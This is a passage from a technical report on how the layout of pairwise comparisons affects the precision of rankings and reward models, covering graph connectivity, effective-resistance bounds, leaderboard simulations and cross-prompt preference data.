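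In the running example, suppose overseers compare each pair within the two trios once. With no cross-group comparisons, λ₂ is 0. One comparison of a2 with b2 raises it to 0.44. Eight more comparisons of the same pair raise it only to 0.90, and further repeats cannot raise it above 1. If the overseers instead compare each of the nine cross-group pairs once, λ₂ is 6.

If each comparison is treated as a one-ohm resistor, the effective resistance between two outputs gives the same kind of information for that pair. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) applies two rules from circuit theory to this problem, and they are enough for simple cases. Resistances add for resistors in a row, and conductances (one divided by the resistance) add for resistors side by side. Within a trio, a1 and a2 have a direct one-ohm connection and a two-ohm path through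 a3, which together give 2/3 of an ohm. With one comparison of a2 with b2, the resistance between a1 and b1 is therefore 2/3 + 1 + 2/3, or 2.33 ohms. Nine comparisons of a2 with b2 reduce it to 1.44 ohms, and one comparison of each cross-group pair reduces it to 0.33 ohms.

Variances follow the same rules. If overseers compare a pair *m* times and prefer one output with probability *p*, the observed log-odds have a variance of about

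$$\frac{1}{m\,p(1-p)}$$

which is 4/*m* when the outputs are equally good. Adding up score differences along a path adds their variances, just as resistances in a row add up. Combining two independent estimates of the same difference adds their precisions, just as conductances do. For outputs of similar quality, the variance of any estimated score difference is therefore about four times the effective resistance between the two outputs. When quality varies, each comparison should count as a resistor of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) ohms instead, and the total resistance is then the variance itself. Han and colleagues prove that the error divided by the square root of this resistance approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of outputs grows, provided the graph is well enough connected.

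### Two groups of 50 outputs and 5,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer has two groups of 50 outputs and can pay for 5,000 comparisons. Of these, *b* are cross-group comparisons that involve all outputs about equally, and the rest cover the pairs within each group evenly. Each cross-group comparison measures the gap between the two groups with a variance of about 4, so the estimated difference between the groups' average scores has a variance of

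$$\frac{4}{b}$$

The table shows the resulting standard errors, in logits.

| Cross-group comparisons | λ₂ | Gap between group averages | Two outputs in the same group | Two outputs in different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The column for outputs in the same group does not change. Moving half the budget to cross-group comparisons barely reduces precision within the groups, because each output still takes part in 100 comparisons, and comparing it with an output from another group also helps to rank it within its own. In this idealised case, a developer gains almost nothing by leaving the groups nearly separate.

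Choosing pairs uniformly at random would avoid the problem. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,500 cross between the groups, so about half the comparisons would link them. With ten equal groups of 50, about 90% would be cross-group comparisons. Assigning work by expertise removes most of these links.

An error in the gap shifts every cross-group difference at once. The earlier example had a review queue with five transcripts from each group. With ten links, one standard error is 0.63 logits, and an error of that size would give one group eight of the ten places.

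Putting all the cross-group comparisons on one pair wastes many of them. With 100 such comparisons, the standard error of the gap between group averages is 0.34 if they are all on one pair and 0.20 if they are scattered. With 2,500, it is 0.39 on one pair and 0.04 scattered. The distance between the two outputs in the pair is then known almost perfectly, but each output's position within its own group is known less precisely because fewer comparisons are left to measure it.

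### How many links a given gap needs

If one group is better by 0.5 logits, an average output from that group should win about 62% of comparisons with an average output from the other. For the gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the developer needs

$$b = \frac{4 \times 1.96^2}{0.5^2} \approx 62$$

cross-group comparisons. Even then, the estimate will fall short of the threshold about half the time, because it is as likely to come out below the true gap as above it. Detecting the gap in four cases out of five takes about 126. The number rises with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 logits needs about 1,540 comparisons just to reach the threshold.

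These figures are approximate, and most of the approximations are optimistic. The value of 4 assumes that the outputs in each comparison are about equally good. In the queue example, where each group's scores run from 0 to 4.9, randomly chosen pairs carry about 59% as much information, so the variance is closer to 6.8/*b*. The normal approximation is rough for ten links, because so few results can all go the same way, which leaves no finite estimate.

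Using several independent overseers matters more. Suppose each linking overseer has a personal bias towards one group, and these biases have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits across overseers. If *K* overseers split the *b* comparisons equally, the variance becomes 0.09/*K* + 4/*b*. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.36 if one overseer makes them all and 0.22 if ten overseers make ten each.

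### How the error grows with the number of outputs

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the total error depends on the layout of the graph. They consider *d* outputs and *n* comparisons, chosen in advance, and add up the squared errors of all *d* scores. Let λ₂′ be the second-smallest eigenvalue after dividing the Laplacian by *n*. For the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the expected total is at most a constant times

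$$\frac{d}{\lambda_2'\, n}$$

The constant depends on how far apart the scores can be, and it grows without limit if their range is unlimited.

No layout can bring the bound below order *d*²/*n*. Each comparison adds 1 to two diagonal entries of the Laplacian, so after dividing by *n*, the diagonal entries sum to 2, as do the eigenvalues. One eigenvalue is zero, and the smallest of the other *d* − 1 is at most their average, 2/(*d* − 1), so the bound is at least of order *d*²/*n*. Shah and colleagues prove separately that no estimation method can improve on this order. The table gives their results for several layouts, with the comparisons spread evenly over the lines of each graph.

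| Layout | Order of the total squared error |
|---|---|
| Every pair compared | *d*²/*n* |
| Star: every output compared with one reference | *d*²/*n* |
| Expander: a few well-scattered partners per output | *d*²/*n* |
| Square grid | Between *d*²/*n* and *d*³/*n* |
| Path: each output compared only with its neighbours | Between *d*³/*n* and *d*⁴/*n* |
| Two dense groups joined by one pair | Between *d*³/*n* and *d*⁴/*n* |

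An expander is a sparse graph in which any set of up to half the outputs has many links to the rest. Comparing only the linked pairs matches the precision of comparing every pair but uses far fewer distinct pairs. Shah and colleagues recommend expanders for small budgets.

To keep the average error per output fixed when the number of outputs doubles, a developer needs twice as many comparisons with the layouts in the first three rows, and between four and eight times as many with a path or two barely joined groups. Asking overseers to pick the best of several outputs instead of the better of two doesn't change the order of the best achievable error, as long as the number shown at once stays small.

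Two dense groups do so badly because sampling the lines evenly almost never picks the one that joins them. With 50 outputs in each group, the graph has 2,450 lines within the groups and one between them, so the joining pair gets only about two of 5,000 comparisons. The formula then gives a standard error of about 1.4 logits for the gap, but this understates the uncertainty. Even if the two linked outputs are equally good, there is a 59% chance that the joining pair gets no comparisons or that all its results go the same way, and then the gap has no finite estimate.

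When comparisons are plentiful, the same reasoning puts the total squared error at the lower end of the range. The joining pair is one of about *d*²/4 lines, so it gets about 4*n*/*d*² comparisons, and the gap has a variance of about *d*²/*n*. An error in the gap moves every output by half that error relative to the overall average, so summing the squares over *d* outputs gives *d*³/(4*n*). Shah and colleagues conjecture a general formula that also gives *d*³/*n* here. The poor result comes from the even sampling as much as from the single link, since assigning 100 of the 5,000 comparisons to the joining pair reduces the standard error from 1.4 to 0.34.

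### Bounds based on resistance

An eigenvalue describes only the worst weakness of a graph, so a bound built on it can be far too pessimistic. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that resistance is the better guide when overseers compare every linked pair *k* times and *k* is large. Their method takes the log-odds for each pair and fits scores by least squares. The relative error in the outputs' strengths (the exponentials of their scores) shrinks in proportion to

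$$\sqrt{\frac{R}{k}}$$

where *R* is a resistance of the graph. The upper bound can use the largest resistance between any two outputs or the average over all pairs, with different penalties for unequal quality. The lower bound, which applies to every possible method, uses the average.

In one of their examples, which is close to a practical design, each of two groups has a reference output. Overseers compare every other output with its own group's reference and compare the two references with each other. The resistance between any two outputs is at most 3 however large the groups are, so the error does not grow with group size. An earlier bound based on eigenvalues grew with the 1.5th power of the number of outputs. With the budget of 5,000 comparisons spread evenly over the 99 compared pairs, the standard error for two non-reference outputs in different groups is 0.49 logits. Giving 500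 of these comparisons to the pair of references reduces it to 0.43.

The *k* required for the guarantee grows with the number of lines on paths between two outputs, multiplied by the square of a logarithm. For two dense groups of 50, it could reach thousands of comparisons per pair. Chen points out that least squares on log-odds also fails outright if one output in any compared pair wins every comparison between them.

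The maximum-likelihood fit avoids that last problem. Chen proves that, with enough comparisons, its error for any pair of outputs comes close to the Cramér-Rao bound, the lowest variance any unbiased estimate can have. Chen also proves that this bound is again a resistance. Better software therefore can't make up for missing links, and a developer can only add comparisons or bring in outside assumptions, such as a prior or shared features.

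In October 2026, Han and colleagues removed several technical conditions that had limited such results to fairly regular graphs. If the scores have a limited range and λ₂ grows faster than (log *n*)², where *n* is now the number of outputs, then with high probability the error for every pair of outputs *i* and *j* is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

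The resistance term is specific to each pair of outputs, while the other term is the same for all pairs and depends on how well connected the whole graph is. An earlier bound in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) also includes the ratio of the largest to the smallest number of outputs that any one output is compared with. That ratio is 99 for a star with 100 outputs, where one output is compared with each of the others and there are no other comparisons, so removing it matters for designs with a common reference.

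For the example with 5,000 comparisons, however, the new bound guarantees little. With 100 links, λ₂ is 4 and (log 100)² is about 21, so the second term alone exceeds five logits even if the unknown constant is only 1. With 2,500 links, that term falls to about 0.2. The standard errors in the earlier table therefore depend on the large-sample approximation, and only simulations can show how accurate it is for weakly linked groups of this size.

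A further result from Han and colleagues explains why the same-group column stayed at 0.28. When overseers compare each pair at most once and the graph is well connected, the resistance between two outputs is close to

$$\frac{1}{d_i} + \frac{1}{d_j}$$

where *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are the numbers of comparisons the two outputs took part in. With 100 comparisons each, the resistance is 0.02, the variance is 0.08 and the standard error is 0.28. Beyond a certain level of connectivity, then, it hardly matters which outputs an output meets, only how often it meets any.

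### A connectivity measure for learned reward functions

Reward models share features across outputs, so counting lines in the comparison graph doesn't describe what they can learn. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity for any set of candidate reward functions. Take two candidates *f* and *g*, and write Δ for the difference between a function's scores for two responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is

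$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \mid x}\big[f(x,y) - g(x,y)\big]}$$

The numerator measures how much the two candidates disagree on the pairs that overseers compared. The denominator measures how much they disagree on the responses for which the developer will use the model, where *x* is a prompt and *y* is a response. The infimum takes the worst case, so connectivity is low if two candidates can almost agree on the compared pairs and still order the test responses differently.

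With one prompt, *m* responses and a separate score for each response, connectivity is the Laplacian's λ₂ multiplied by *m* and divided by the number of comparisons. For the two groups of 50, treated as responses to one prompt, connectivity is *b*/1,250, which is 2 with 2,500 links, 0.08 with 100 and 0.008 with ten.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the true reward function *r** is among the candidates, the trained one satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

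$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta \hat r - \Delta r^*)^2\big] \lesssim \frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\cdot\frac{1}{c_B}\left(\mathfrak{R} + M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of comparisons, and ≲ hides a constant. ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the candidate functions can fit pure noise. *M*_B and *c*_B depend only on the largest score *B* that a candidate can give. In the proof, standard learning theory bounds the error on the kinds of pairs that overseers compared, and dividing by the connectivity turns this into a bound for the responses on which the developer will use the model. Reducing the number of links from 2,500 to ten multiplies the bound by 250.

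A second theorem turns this into a bound on accuracy. The share of pairs that the model orders correctly is at least the share whose true margin exceeds a threshold *k*, minus a penalty proportional to 1/(*k*²λ_conn). Low connectivity therefore reduces accuracy most on pairs close in quality.

The bound is much looser than those for separate scores. The part that depends explicitly on the sample size *n* shrinks only as 1/√*n*, while the squared error for separate scores shrinks as 1/*n*. The factor 1/*c*_B is about 10 if scores stay between −1 and 1, but about 400 if they range from −3 to 3. The bound is more useful for comparing two ways of collecting data than for predicting an error.

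The measure also does not show whether the data determine an ordering across prompts. Its denominator is the within-prompt variance of *f* − *g*, averaged over prompts. If *g* equals *f* plus a different constant for every prompt, the constants cancel in both the numerator and this variance, so the pair has no effect on the measure. A dataset can therefore have excellent connectivity by this measure and contain no information about whether a response to one prompt should outrank a response to another.

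A developer who needs a global order could replace the denominator with the variance over the whole pool of responses. For any network that can add a constant per prompt, the ratio is then zero until overseers compare responses to different prompts, because the same *f* and *g* agree on every compared pair but disagree over the pool. For linear rewards, the modified measure is the smallest ratio between how much a combination of features varies across compared pairs and how much it varies across the pool. In the earlier example, where a feature marks whether a report is from cardiology or oncology, the ratio is zero when no comparison links the specialties and barely positive when one does.

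Pukdee and colleagues leave open how to raise connectivity in practice. When each output has its own score, the resistance formulas show fairly specifically how to raise it.

### Why lopsided pairs teach little

A comparison is most informative when its result is hard to predict. Bong and Rinaldo therefore weight each line of the graph by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that overseers prefer one output to the other. The weight is 0.25 for an even pair and falls as the preference gets stronger. If overseers prefer one output 95% of the time, the weight is 0.0475, and matching the precision of an even pair takes about five times as many comparisons. At 99%, it takes about 25 times as many. A gap between groups that needs 62 comparisons of evenly matched outputs would need about 320 at 95%.

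The bound from Li and colleagues also gets worse as the gap between compared outputs grows, but it overstates the increase in error. It contains a factor of *e* raised to twice the largest gap, which is about 400 for a gap of three logits. The actual standard error for a pair three logits apart is only about 2.4 times that of an evenly matched pair.

Groups of very different quality are easier to link through outputs of intermediate quality. If two outputs are six logits apart, the worse one wins about one comparison in 400, and *m* direct comparisons estimate the gap with a variance of about 405/*m*. With an intermediate output three logits from each, and half the comparisons on either side, the variance is about 89/*m*, so the same precision takes less than a quarter as many comparisons. Chen's theorem is consistent with this, because it limits the gaps between outputs that overseers actually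 compare but not the gap between the best and worst outputs overall.

Comparing each output only with its nearest neighbours in quality also has a drawback, because it makes the graph a path, which is one of the worst layouts in the table. Chen studied a compromise, with *n* outputs in a line and comparisons only between those up to *r* places apart. Outputs at opposite ends are almost as easy to compare as neighbours once *r* reaches the order of √*n*, or about 100 places for 10,000 outputs. If the outputs form a square grid, *r* only needs to reach the order of √(log *n*), or about three steps for 10,000 outputs.

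Distance in these graphs could represent differences in subject matter instead of quality. Cardiologists who can also judge some reports on lung disease, and lung specialists who can judge some on infections, could then support one ordering of reports in all three fields without anyone who knows them all. Their areas of expertise would have to overlap broadly, and in more than one direction.

### Where to place the links

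A common reference output is the easiest design to run, because each overseer compares their own outputs with the reference and never has to look at another group's. With 5,000 comparisons spread evenly over 100 outputs, each output is compared with the reference about 50 times, and the standard error of the difference between any two outputs' scores is 0.40 logits. It would be 0.28 if overseers compared all pairs. The reference design would need twice as many comparisons to match that.

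If the reference is three logits worse than every other output, the standard error rises from 0.40 to 0.94. A star also contains no loops, so it offers no way to check for a faulty link. Using several references of different quality helps with both problems. When every other output is compared equally often with each of four references, the standard error between two of those outputs is still about 0.39, and the loops through different references allow consistency checks. Overseers must still be able to judge the references, which is hard to arrange when one group of outputs is poems and the other is programs.

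Sharing outputs between overseers links their groups through comparisons made in their normal work. Suppose B receives one of A's outputs and compares it 100 times with B's own outputs. The estimated gap between the two groups then has a variance of about 4/100 from B's comparisons, plus another 4/100 because A's comparisons place the shared output only imperfectly within A's group, so the standard error is 0.28. If B instead compares ten of A's outputs with B's own, ten times each, the second part of the variance falls to 4/1,000 and the standard error falls to 0.21 for the same amount of work. Sharing several outputs with a few comparisons each is therefore better than sharing one with many, and it can also reveal a difference in sensitivity between overseers.

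Random cross-group comparisons suit a pool of overseers who can judge any output. Han and colleagues prove that all estimated score differences become accurate as the number of outputs, *n*, grows if every pair has at least some minimum chance of being compared, and *n* times that minimum grows faster than (log *n*)². The value of (log *n*)² is about 21 for 100 outputs and 85 for 10,000, which gives a rough idea of how many random partners each output might need. The result sets no upper limit on how often a pair is compared, so overseers can compare outputs within their own groups as much as they like, provided every cross-group pair still has the minimum chance of being compared.

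With more than two groups, how the cross-group comparisons are distributed among pairs of groups matters as much as their number. Suppose there are 450 cross-group comparisons among ten groups, and the scores within each group are already precise. The table shows the standard errors for the gaps between group averages.

| Layout of the 450 links | Directly linked groups | Groups furthest apart |
|---|---|---|
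| Chain from the first group to the tenth, 50 per link | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Nine groups each linked to one central group, 50 per link | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| All 45 pairs of groups, 10 per link | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Linked groups are equally well placed in all three layouts, so a developer who checks only those would miss the weakness of the chain.

Links with few comparisons per pair can create bias as well as random error. Han and colleagues analyse two outputs that are never compared directly but are each compared *L* times with every one of *m* intermediate outputs. One lies log 2 (about 0.69 logits) above the intermediates and the other lies the same distance below. The estimated difference between the two has a standard error of 3/√(*mL*) and an upward bias of 3/(4*L*). Adding intermediates reduces only the standard error, so the bias exceeds it when there are more than 16*L* intermediates. In such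 a design, more comparisons per pair help more than further intermediates.

### Choosing links adaptively

A developer who collects comparisons in stages can use the early results to choose later pairs. Suppose the current estimate of a score difference has variance *V*. One more comparison of that pair adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the precision, so the new variance *V*′ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{V'} = \frac{1}{V} + p(1-p)$$

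A sensible rule is to pick the pair with the largest product *V* · *p*(1 − *p*), which favours pairs that are both poorly known and evenly matched.

In the example with only ten links, this product is 0.12 for an evenly matched pair from different groups and 0.02 for an evenly matched pair from the same group. A cross-group pair at 95% to 5% also scores about 0.02, so at that stage even a lopsided link is worth as much as the best comparison within a group. Once half the budget has been used on links, cross-group pairs lose this advantage and only evenness matters.

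The developer can also use the results of the first few links to choose the next ones. If a middling *a* always beats a middling *b*, the developer can try a weaker *a* or a stronger *b* until the results are mixed. Groups that overlap in quality always contain some evenly matched pairs. In the queue example, finding them would reduce the variance of the gap by about 40%, from about 6.8/*b* towards 4/*b*. A developer who needs only the top of the queue can concentrate on pairs near the cutoff and leave the rest of the ordering rough.

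The bounds from Shah and colleagues apply to pairs chosen in advance, so they do not cover this procedure. Adaptive choice also depends on the model being correct. If no set of scores fits the overseers' preferences, the fitted order depends on how often each pair appears, and an adaptive rule would change those frequencies based on its earlier estimates. Choosing a fixed share of the links at random limits this effect and gives the developer a sample of comparisons for checking the result.

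## Experiments with simulated judges

Simulation lets researchers check a recovered ordering directly, which they can't do with real outputs because the true order is unknown. They choose the true scores, generate judgments from them, and measure how closely the fitted scores match. They also decide which pairs the judges compare, so they can remove links between groups while holding everything else fixed.

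Experiments with simulated judges depend on strong assumptions about how judges behave. Most simulations use a formula to turn the true scores of two outputs into the probability that a judge prefers the first, then draw the judge's answer at random with that probability. Such judges don't get tired, share biases or lack the expertise to judge a pair. A method that fails with them will probably fail with real overseers too, but success with them is weaker evidence that the method will work in practice.

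Han and colleagues used simulations to check their theory about standard errors, running 1,000 trials per design. In one design, they drew true scores between −1.5 and 1.5 and compared each pair of *n* outputs once with probability 0.75/√*n*. With 1,000 outputs, each was compared with about 24 others. They then raised the comparison rate for a small set of outputs. The estimates for those outputs remained consistent, but the normal approximation became less accurate.

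Neither of their two synthetic designs has large groups joined by a few links, which is where the earlier standard errors are most in doubt. A simple case of this kind can be calculated without simulation. Suppose one group is better by 0.5 logits, the scores within each group are known, and ten comparisons link average outputs from the two groups. The better group wins most of the ten comparisons 69% of the time, ties 18% and loses 13%. Counting half the ties as errors gives a 22% chance of choosing the wrong group, and the standard error of 0.63 logits gives 21%. The approximation therefore works well for this question even with ten links.

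### Connectivity and accuracy in a small network

Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem about connectivity and accuracy on 16 items, each a random list of 128 numbers. Any item could serve as the prompt or as a response. A fixed two-layer neural network gave each combination of prompt and response a true score between −1 and 1, and a second network of the same design was trained to predict these scores from simulated comparisons. Accuracy was the share of response pairs that the second network ordered correctly, averaged over five runs.

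They varied connectivity by changing which responses appeared in the comparisons. They drew each rejected response with probability proportional to *e* raised to α times its true score, and adjusted the distribution of chosen responses to match, so that the comparisons always reflected the same true scores. At α = 16, nearly all comparisons were between high-scoring responses, and at α = −16, nearly all were between low-scoring ones. At α = −0.5, all pairs appeared about equally often.

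| α | Responses that judges mostly compare | Estimated connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | Lowest-scoring | 0.033 |
| −4 | Low-scoring | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | All, about equally | 3.97 |
| 4 | High-scoring | 0.49 |
| 16 | Highest-scoring | 0.006 |

Low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to connectivity being a worst-case measure. Low connectivity means that some score functions are hard to learn, but the true one may not be among them. That would explain good accuracy at low connectivity better than poor accuracy at high connectivity. Small margins are a more likely reason for the latter, and two further experiments support this.

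In the first of these, they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, so that any two responses to a prompt differed by at least 0.125. The network then learned the order much more accurately from small samples. The improvement was largest for pairs whose true scores had been closest, and shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

In the second experiment, they multiplied all true scores by a factor β and searched for the distribution of rejected responses that gave the highest connectivity. This raised connectivity for every β, but improved accuracy only when β was large. When β is small, the judges' choices are nearly random, and rearranging the comparisons cannot make up for that. For example, if the largest gap between scaled scores is 0.2 logits, the better response never wins more than 55% of the time. A developer whose overseers can barely tell outputs apart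 can therefore expect little benefit from extra links alone.

The search for the best distribution also used the true scores, which a developer doesn't have. Low connectivity in these experiments meant that some responses hardly ever appeared. If responses were instead compared thoroughly within groups but rarely between them, most of the error would be in the offset between groups.

### A test on four preference datasets

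Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real preference data. They used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn responses into lists of numbers. For each of four datasets, they trained a linear reward model on 10,000 comparisons. They then tested all four on responses from one dataset, UltraFeedback, with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the simulated judge that supplied the correct answers.

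| Training data | Margin | Connectivity to the test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP produced a better reward model than HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback, which had the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, produced the best model. But connectivity doesn't explain every difference. HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF, yet its model was 0.8 points less accurate, a difference only slightly larger than the standard error of about 0.6.

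Subject matter could also explain much of the pattern. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while the test set contains general instructions. Only the UltraFeedback model was tested on the kind of data it had learned from. The datasets may also differ in how well their original labels agree with Skywork's judgments. Four datasets are too few to separate these effects. A cleaner test would remove comparisons from one dataset in ways that lower connectivity, while keeping the topics and the number of comparisons fixed.

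The connectivity values are also hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, connectivity is exactly 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but the estimate for UltraFeedback is about 0.0009. Part of the difference may be sampling error. Connectivity depends on the combination of features that the training data cover worst, and with 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, some combination will look poorly covered by chance.

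### Seven models on a restricted graph

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated a leaderboard of seven models, A to G, with known ratings from 1,450 down to 1,000. They generated 2,000 battles (Chatbot Arena's term for comparisons) on each of two graphs. Any two models could meet in the dense graph, but only certain pairs could meet in the restricted one. The researchers then fitted scores with Chatbot Arena's code.

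The dense graph gave the correct order. The restricted graph placed A, B and C correctly but misplaced D, E, F and G. The dense graph's success fits the theory. The closest neighbours are about 50 points apart, or 0.29 logits if the ratings use the usual scale, on which 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. Spreading 2,000 battles evenly over the 21 pairs gives a standard error of about 0.12 logits for such a gap, so a correct order was likely.

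The failure of the restricted graph is harder to interpret because Singh and colleagues call it both sparse and disconnected. More battles between the same pairs would eventually correct the order if the graph was only sparse, but not if it was disconnected. The number of battles between A and B, 437, suggests it was disconnected. If the other permitted pairs met about as often, there were only four or five permitted pairs, and connecting seven models takes at least six. But other pairs may have met less often, in which case there could have been more of them.

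If the graph was disconnected, the software determined the order across components. The code fits scores by logistic regression. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, a 2024 discussion on the leaderboard's page, the user eduagarcia asked why the published scores differed from those computed with the same code. A maintainer replied that the data and settings were identical, that the fit used no penalty on extreme scores, and that numerical error in the solver had caused the difference.

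Without a penalty, the fit doesn't determine the offset between disconnected components, so the offset depends on where the solver starts. Each battle pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by the same amount. A solver that starts with equal scores and follows these pushes never changes a component's average, so all components end up with the same average. Ridge regularisation also makes the averages equal, but here they are equal without anyone having chosen that.

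If the simulated graph had separated A, B and C from the other four, the software would have equalised the two groups' average ratings, whose true values are about 1,363 and 1,113. This would have put D within a point of A, and C within a point of G, even though D's true rating is 250 points below A's and C's is 250 above G's. In the actual simulation, A, B and C kept their places, so the graph was probably not split this way.

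The leaderboard has since moved to a faster package, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so these details may not apply to its current rankings.

### When the mix of tasks changes

A well-connected graph can also give a misleading order if comparisons on different parts of it measure different things. Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulation with four models, A to D, and two types of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. There were two phases of 1,000 battles each, mostly on the first type of task and then mostly on the second. In one version all four models took part in both phases, and in the other D took part only in the first.

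Retiring D changed the whole order. A and D fell, and B and C rose. No model's ability had changed, and the judges compared A, B and C with each other in the second phase as before.

This happens because the Bradley-Terry model uses B's old record against D to place B, which also moves B relative to A and C. If each phase had contained only one type of task, B would have won 55% of its battles with D over both phases, a lead of 0.2 logits. With D gone after the first phase, B's record would have stayed at 90%, a lead of 2.2 logits. The actual phases mixed task types, so the effect was smaller.

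Singh and colleagues treat the ranking without retirement as the true one. That ranking is a fair average over the whole history, but it gives old tasks as much weight as new ones, so it is also out of date if users now bring mostly the second type of task. A developer who changes the instructions to overseers halfway through a project faces the same problem, because outputs that appeared only in the first half keep results from the old standard. Recording the task type and date of each comparison would at least let the developer fit the two periods separately.

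### Recovering the views of different judges

Yu and colleagues generated data from their own model of consensus, sensitivity and taste, with eight items and four judges who disagree on one trait. They ran 50 simulations for each setting and varied the number of comparisons from 400 to 3,000. They fitted their full model, a pooled Bradley-Terry model, a model in which judges differ only in sensitivity, and separate scores for each judge, which they simplified afterwards.

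The full model recovered the scores and the consensus order more accurately as comparisons accumulated, and its advantage grew with the amount of disagreement. The pooled and sensitivity-only models converged on the wrong scores, so more data did not correct the error. Fitting each judge separately avoided that bias but gave noisier estimates. In a further test, the judges differed only in sensitivity, and the full model remained stable even though it fitted an additional trait that those judges lacked.

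These results are favourable partly because the data came from the model that Yu and colleagues were testing. The 800 comparisons were also spread almost evenly over four judges and 28 pairs, with about seven for each combination of judge and pair. Every judge therefore saw all the items, so the tests don't show how well the method works when each judge sees only some of them. A simulation to test this would give each judge a subset of the items and vary how many items the subsets share.

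Another of their simulations breaks the model's assumptions and comes closer to oversight by specialists. Nine judges compare 12 items on a mixture of tasks, 65% coding and 35% mathematics. Six judges are reliable only on mathematics and three only on coding, and they choose almost at random outside their field. Item A is better at coding and item B at mathematics. None of the fitted models receives a label for the type of task.

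Since most tasks are coding tasks, competent judges would prefer A 65% of the time. Pooling ranks B above A because most of this panel can judge only mathematics. Each mathematics judge picks A about 33% of the time and each coding judge about 82% of the time, which averages 49% across the panel. With 4,800 comparisons per judge, the pooled model ranked A above B in none of the 50 runs, the sensitivity-only model in 35, and the full model in 48. The full model also predicted 71.4% of held-out choices correctly, compared with about 55% for the other two.

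The full model succeeds here partly because it averages log-odds, which gives more weight to the coding judges, whose overall preference for A is stronger than the mathematics judges' preference for B. However, the nine judges' average log-odds for this pair put A ahead by only 0.03 logits, so a slightly different panel or mixture of tasks could reverse the order. When each comparison can be labelled as coding or mathematics, using only the judges who are competent in that field would be more dependable.

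### Comparisons between answers to different prompts

Overseers could supply the links between prompts that ordinary preference data lack by comparing responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tested how such comparisons affect reward models. They generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets using six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning. An existing reward model labelled 40,000 pairs in place of human judges, with random errors that became rarer as the gap between its scores for the two responses grew.

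Sun and colleagues paired responses to the same prompt in the standard condition and paired responses at random across prompts in the other. They trained new reward models on each set of labels and used them to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. The stand-in judge then scored the chosen responses. Training on cross-prompt comparisons led to better choices on both datasets and with three types of reward model.

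Two further conditions suggest why. Sun and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and paired either the two in the middle of the quality range or the best with the worst. Cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal with the two middle responses, where training on same-prompt pairs often produced a reward model of little use, but they made little difference with the best and worst. Across all conditions, the benefit was closely related to how similar in quality the same-prompt responses were. Randomly sampled responses to one prompt were nearly as similar as the two middle ones, so the problem is likely to be common in practice.

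So the gain seems to come mostly from larger differences in quality. Suppose the scores of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of one logit. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model then labels about 72% of random same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average score also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of one logit, the judge labels about 78% of random cross-prompt pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions about how scores vary, cross-prompt pairing never lowers the expected share of correct labels.

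This seems to conflict with the earlier result that lopsided pairs teach little. That result concerned outputs with separate scores, for which the information in a comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). When a reward model learns the weight of a shared feature, a larger difference in that feature also makes the comparison more informative. For a reward with a single feature, the information is proportional to

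$$x^2\,p(1-p)$$

where *x* is the gap between the two responses in logits. A gap of one logit gives over three times as much information as a gap of half a logit. The peak is at about 2.4 logits, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Beyond that, the outcome becomes too predictable.

The experiment doesn't measure how much links between prompts contribute to a global order, because choosing the best of 500 responses to one prompt uses only the order within that prompt. The 40,000 comparisons are also too few to connect about 80,000 responses, so any link between most of them must come from features the reward model learned.

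An experiment could isolate the effect of linking by matching the quality gaps in the two conditions and then testing how well the reward models order responses across prompts. It would also need a reliable true order to compare against. The simulated judge scores every response on one scale, but if it learned from same-prompt comparisons, as most reward models do, the offsets between its scores for different prompts are partly arbitrary. The new reward models would then learn those offsets as if they were real differences in quality.

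Real overseers may also find these comparisons difficult or meaningless. It isn't obvious whether a correct answer to an easy arithmetic question is better than a nearly correct answer to a hard medical one. This problem doesn't arise with the simulated judge, which only subtracts one score from another.

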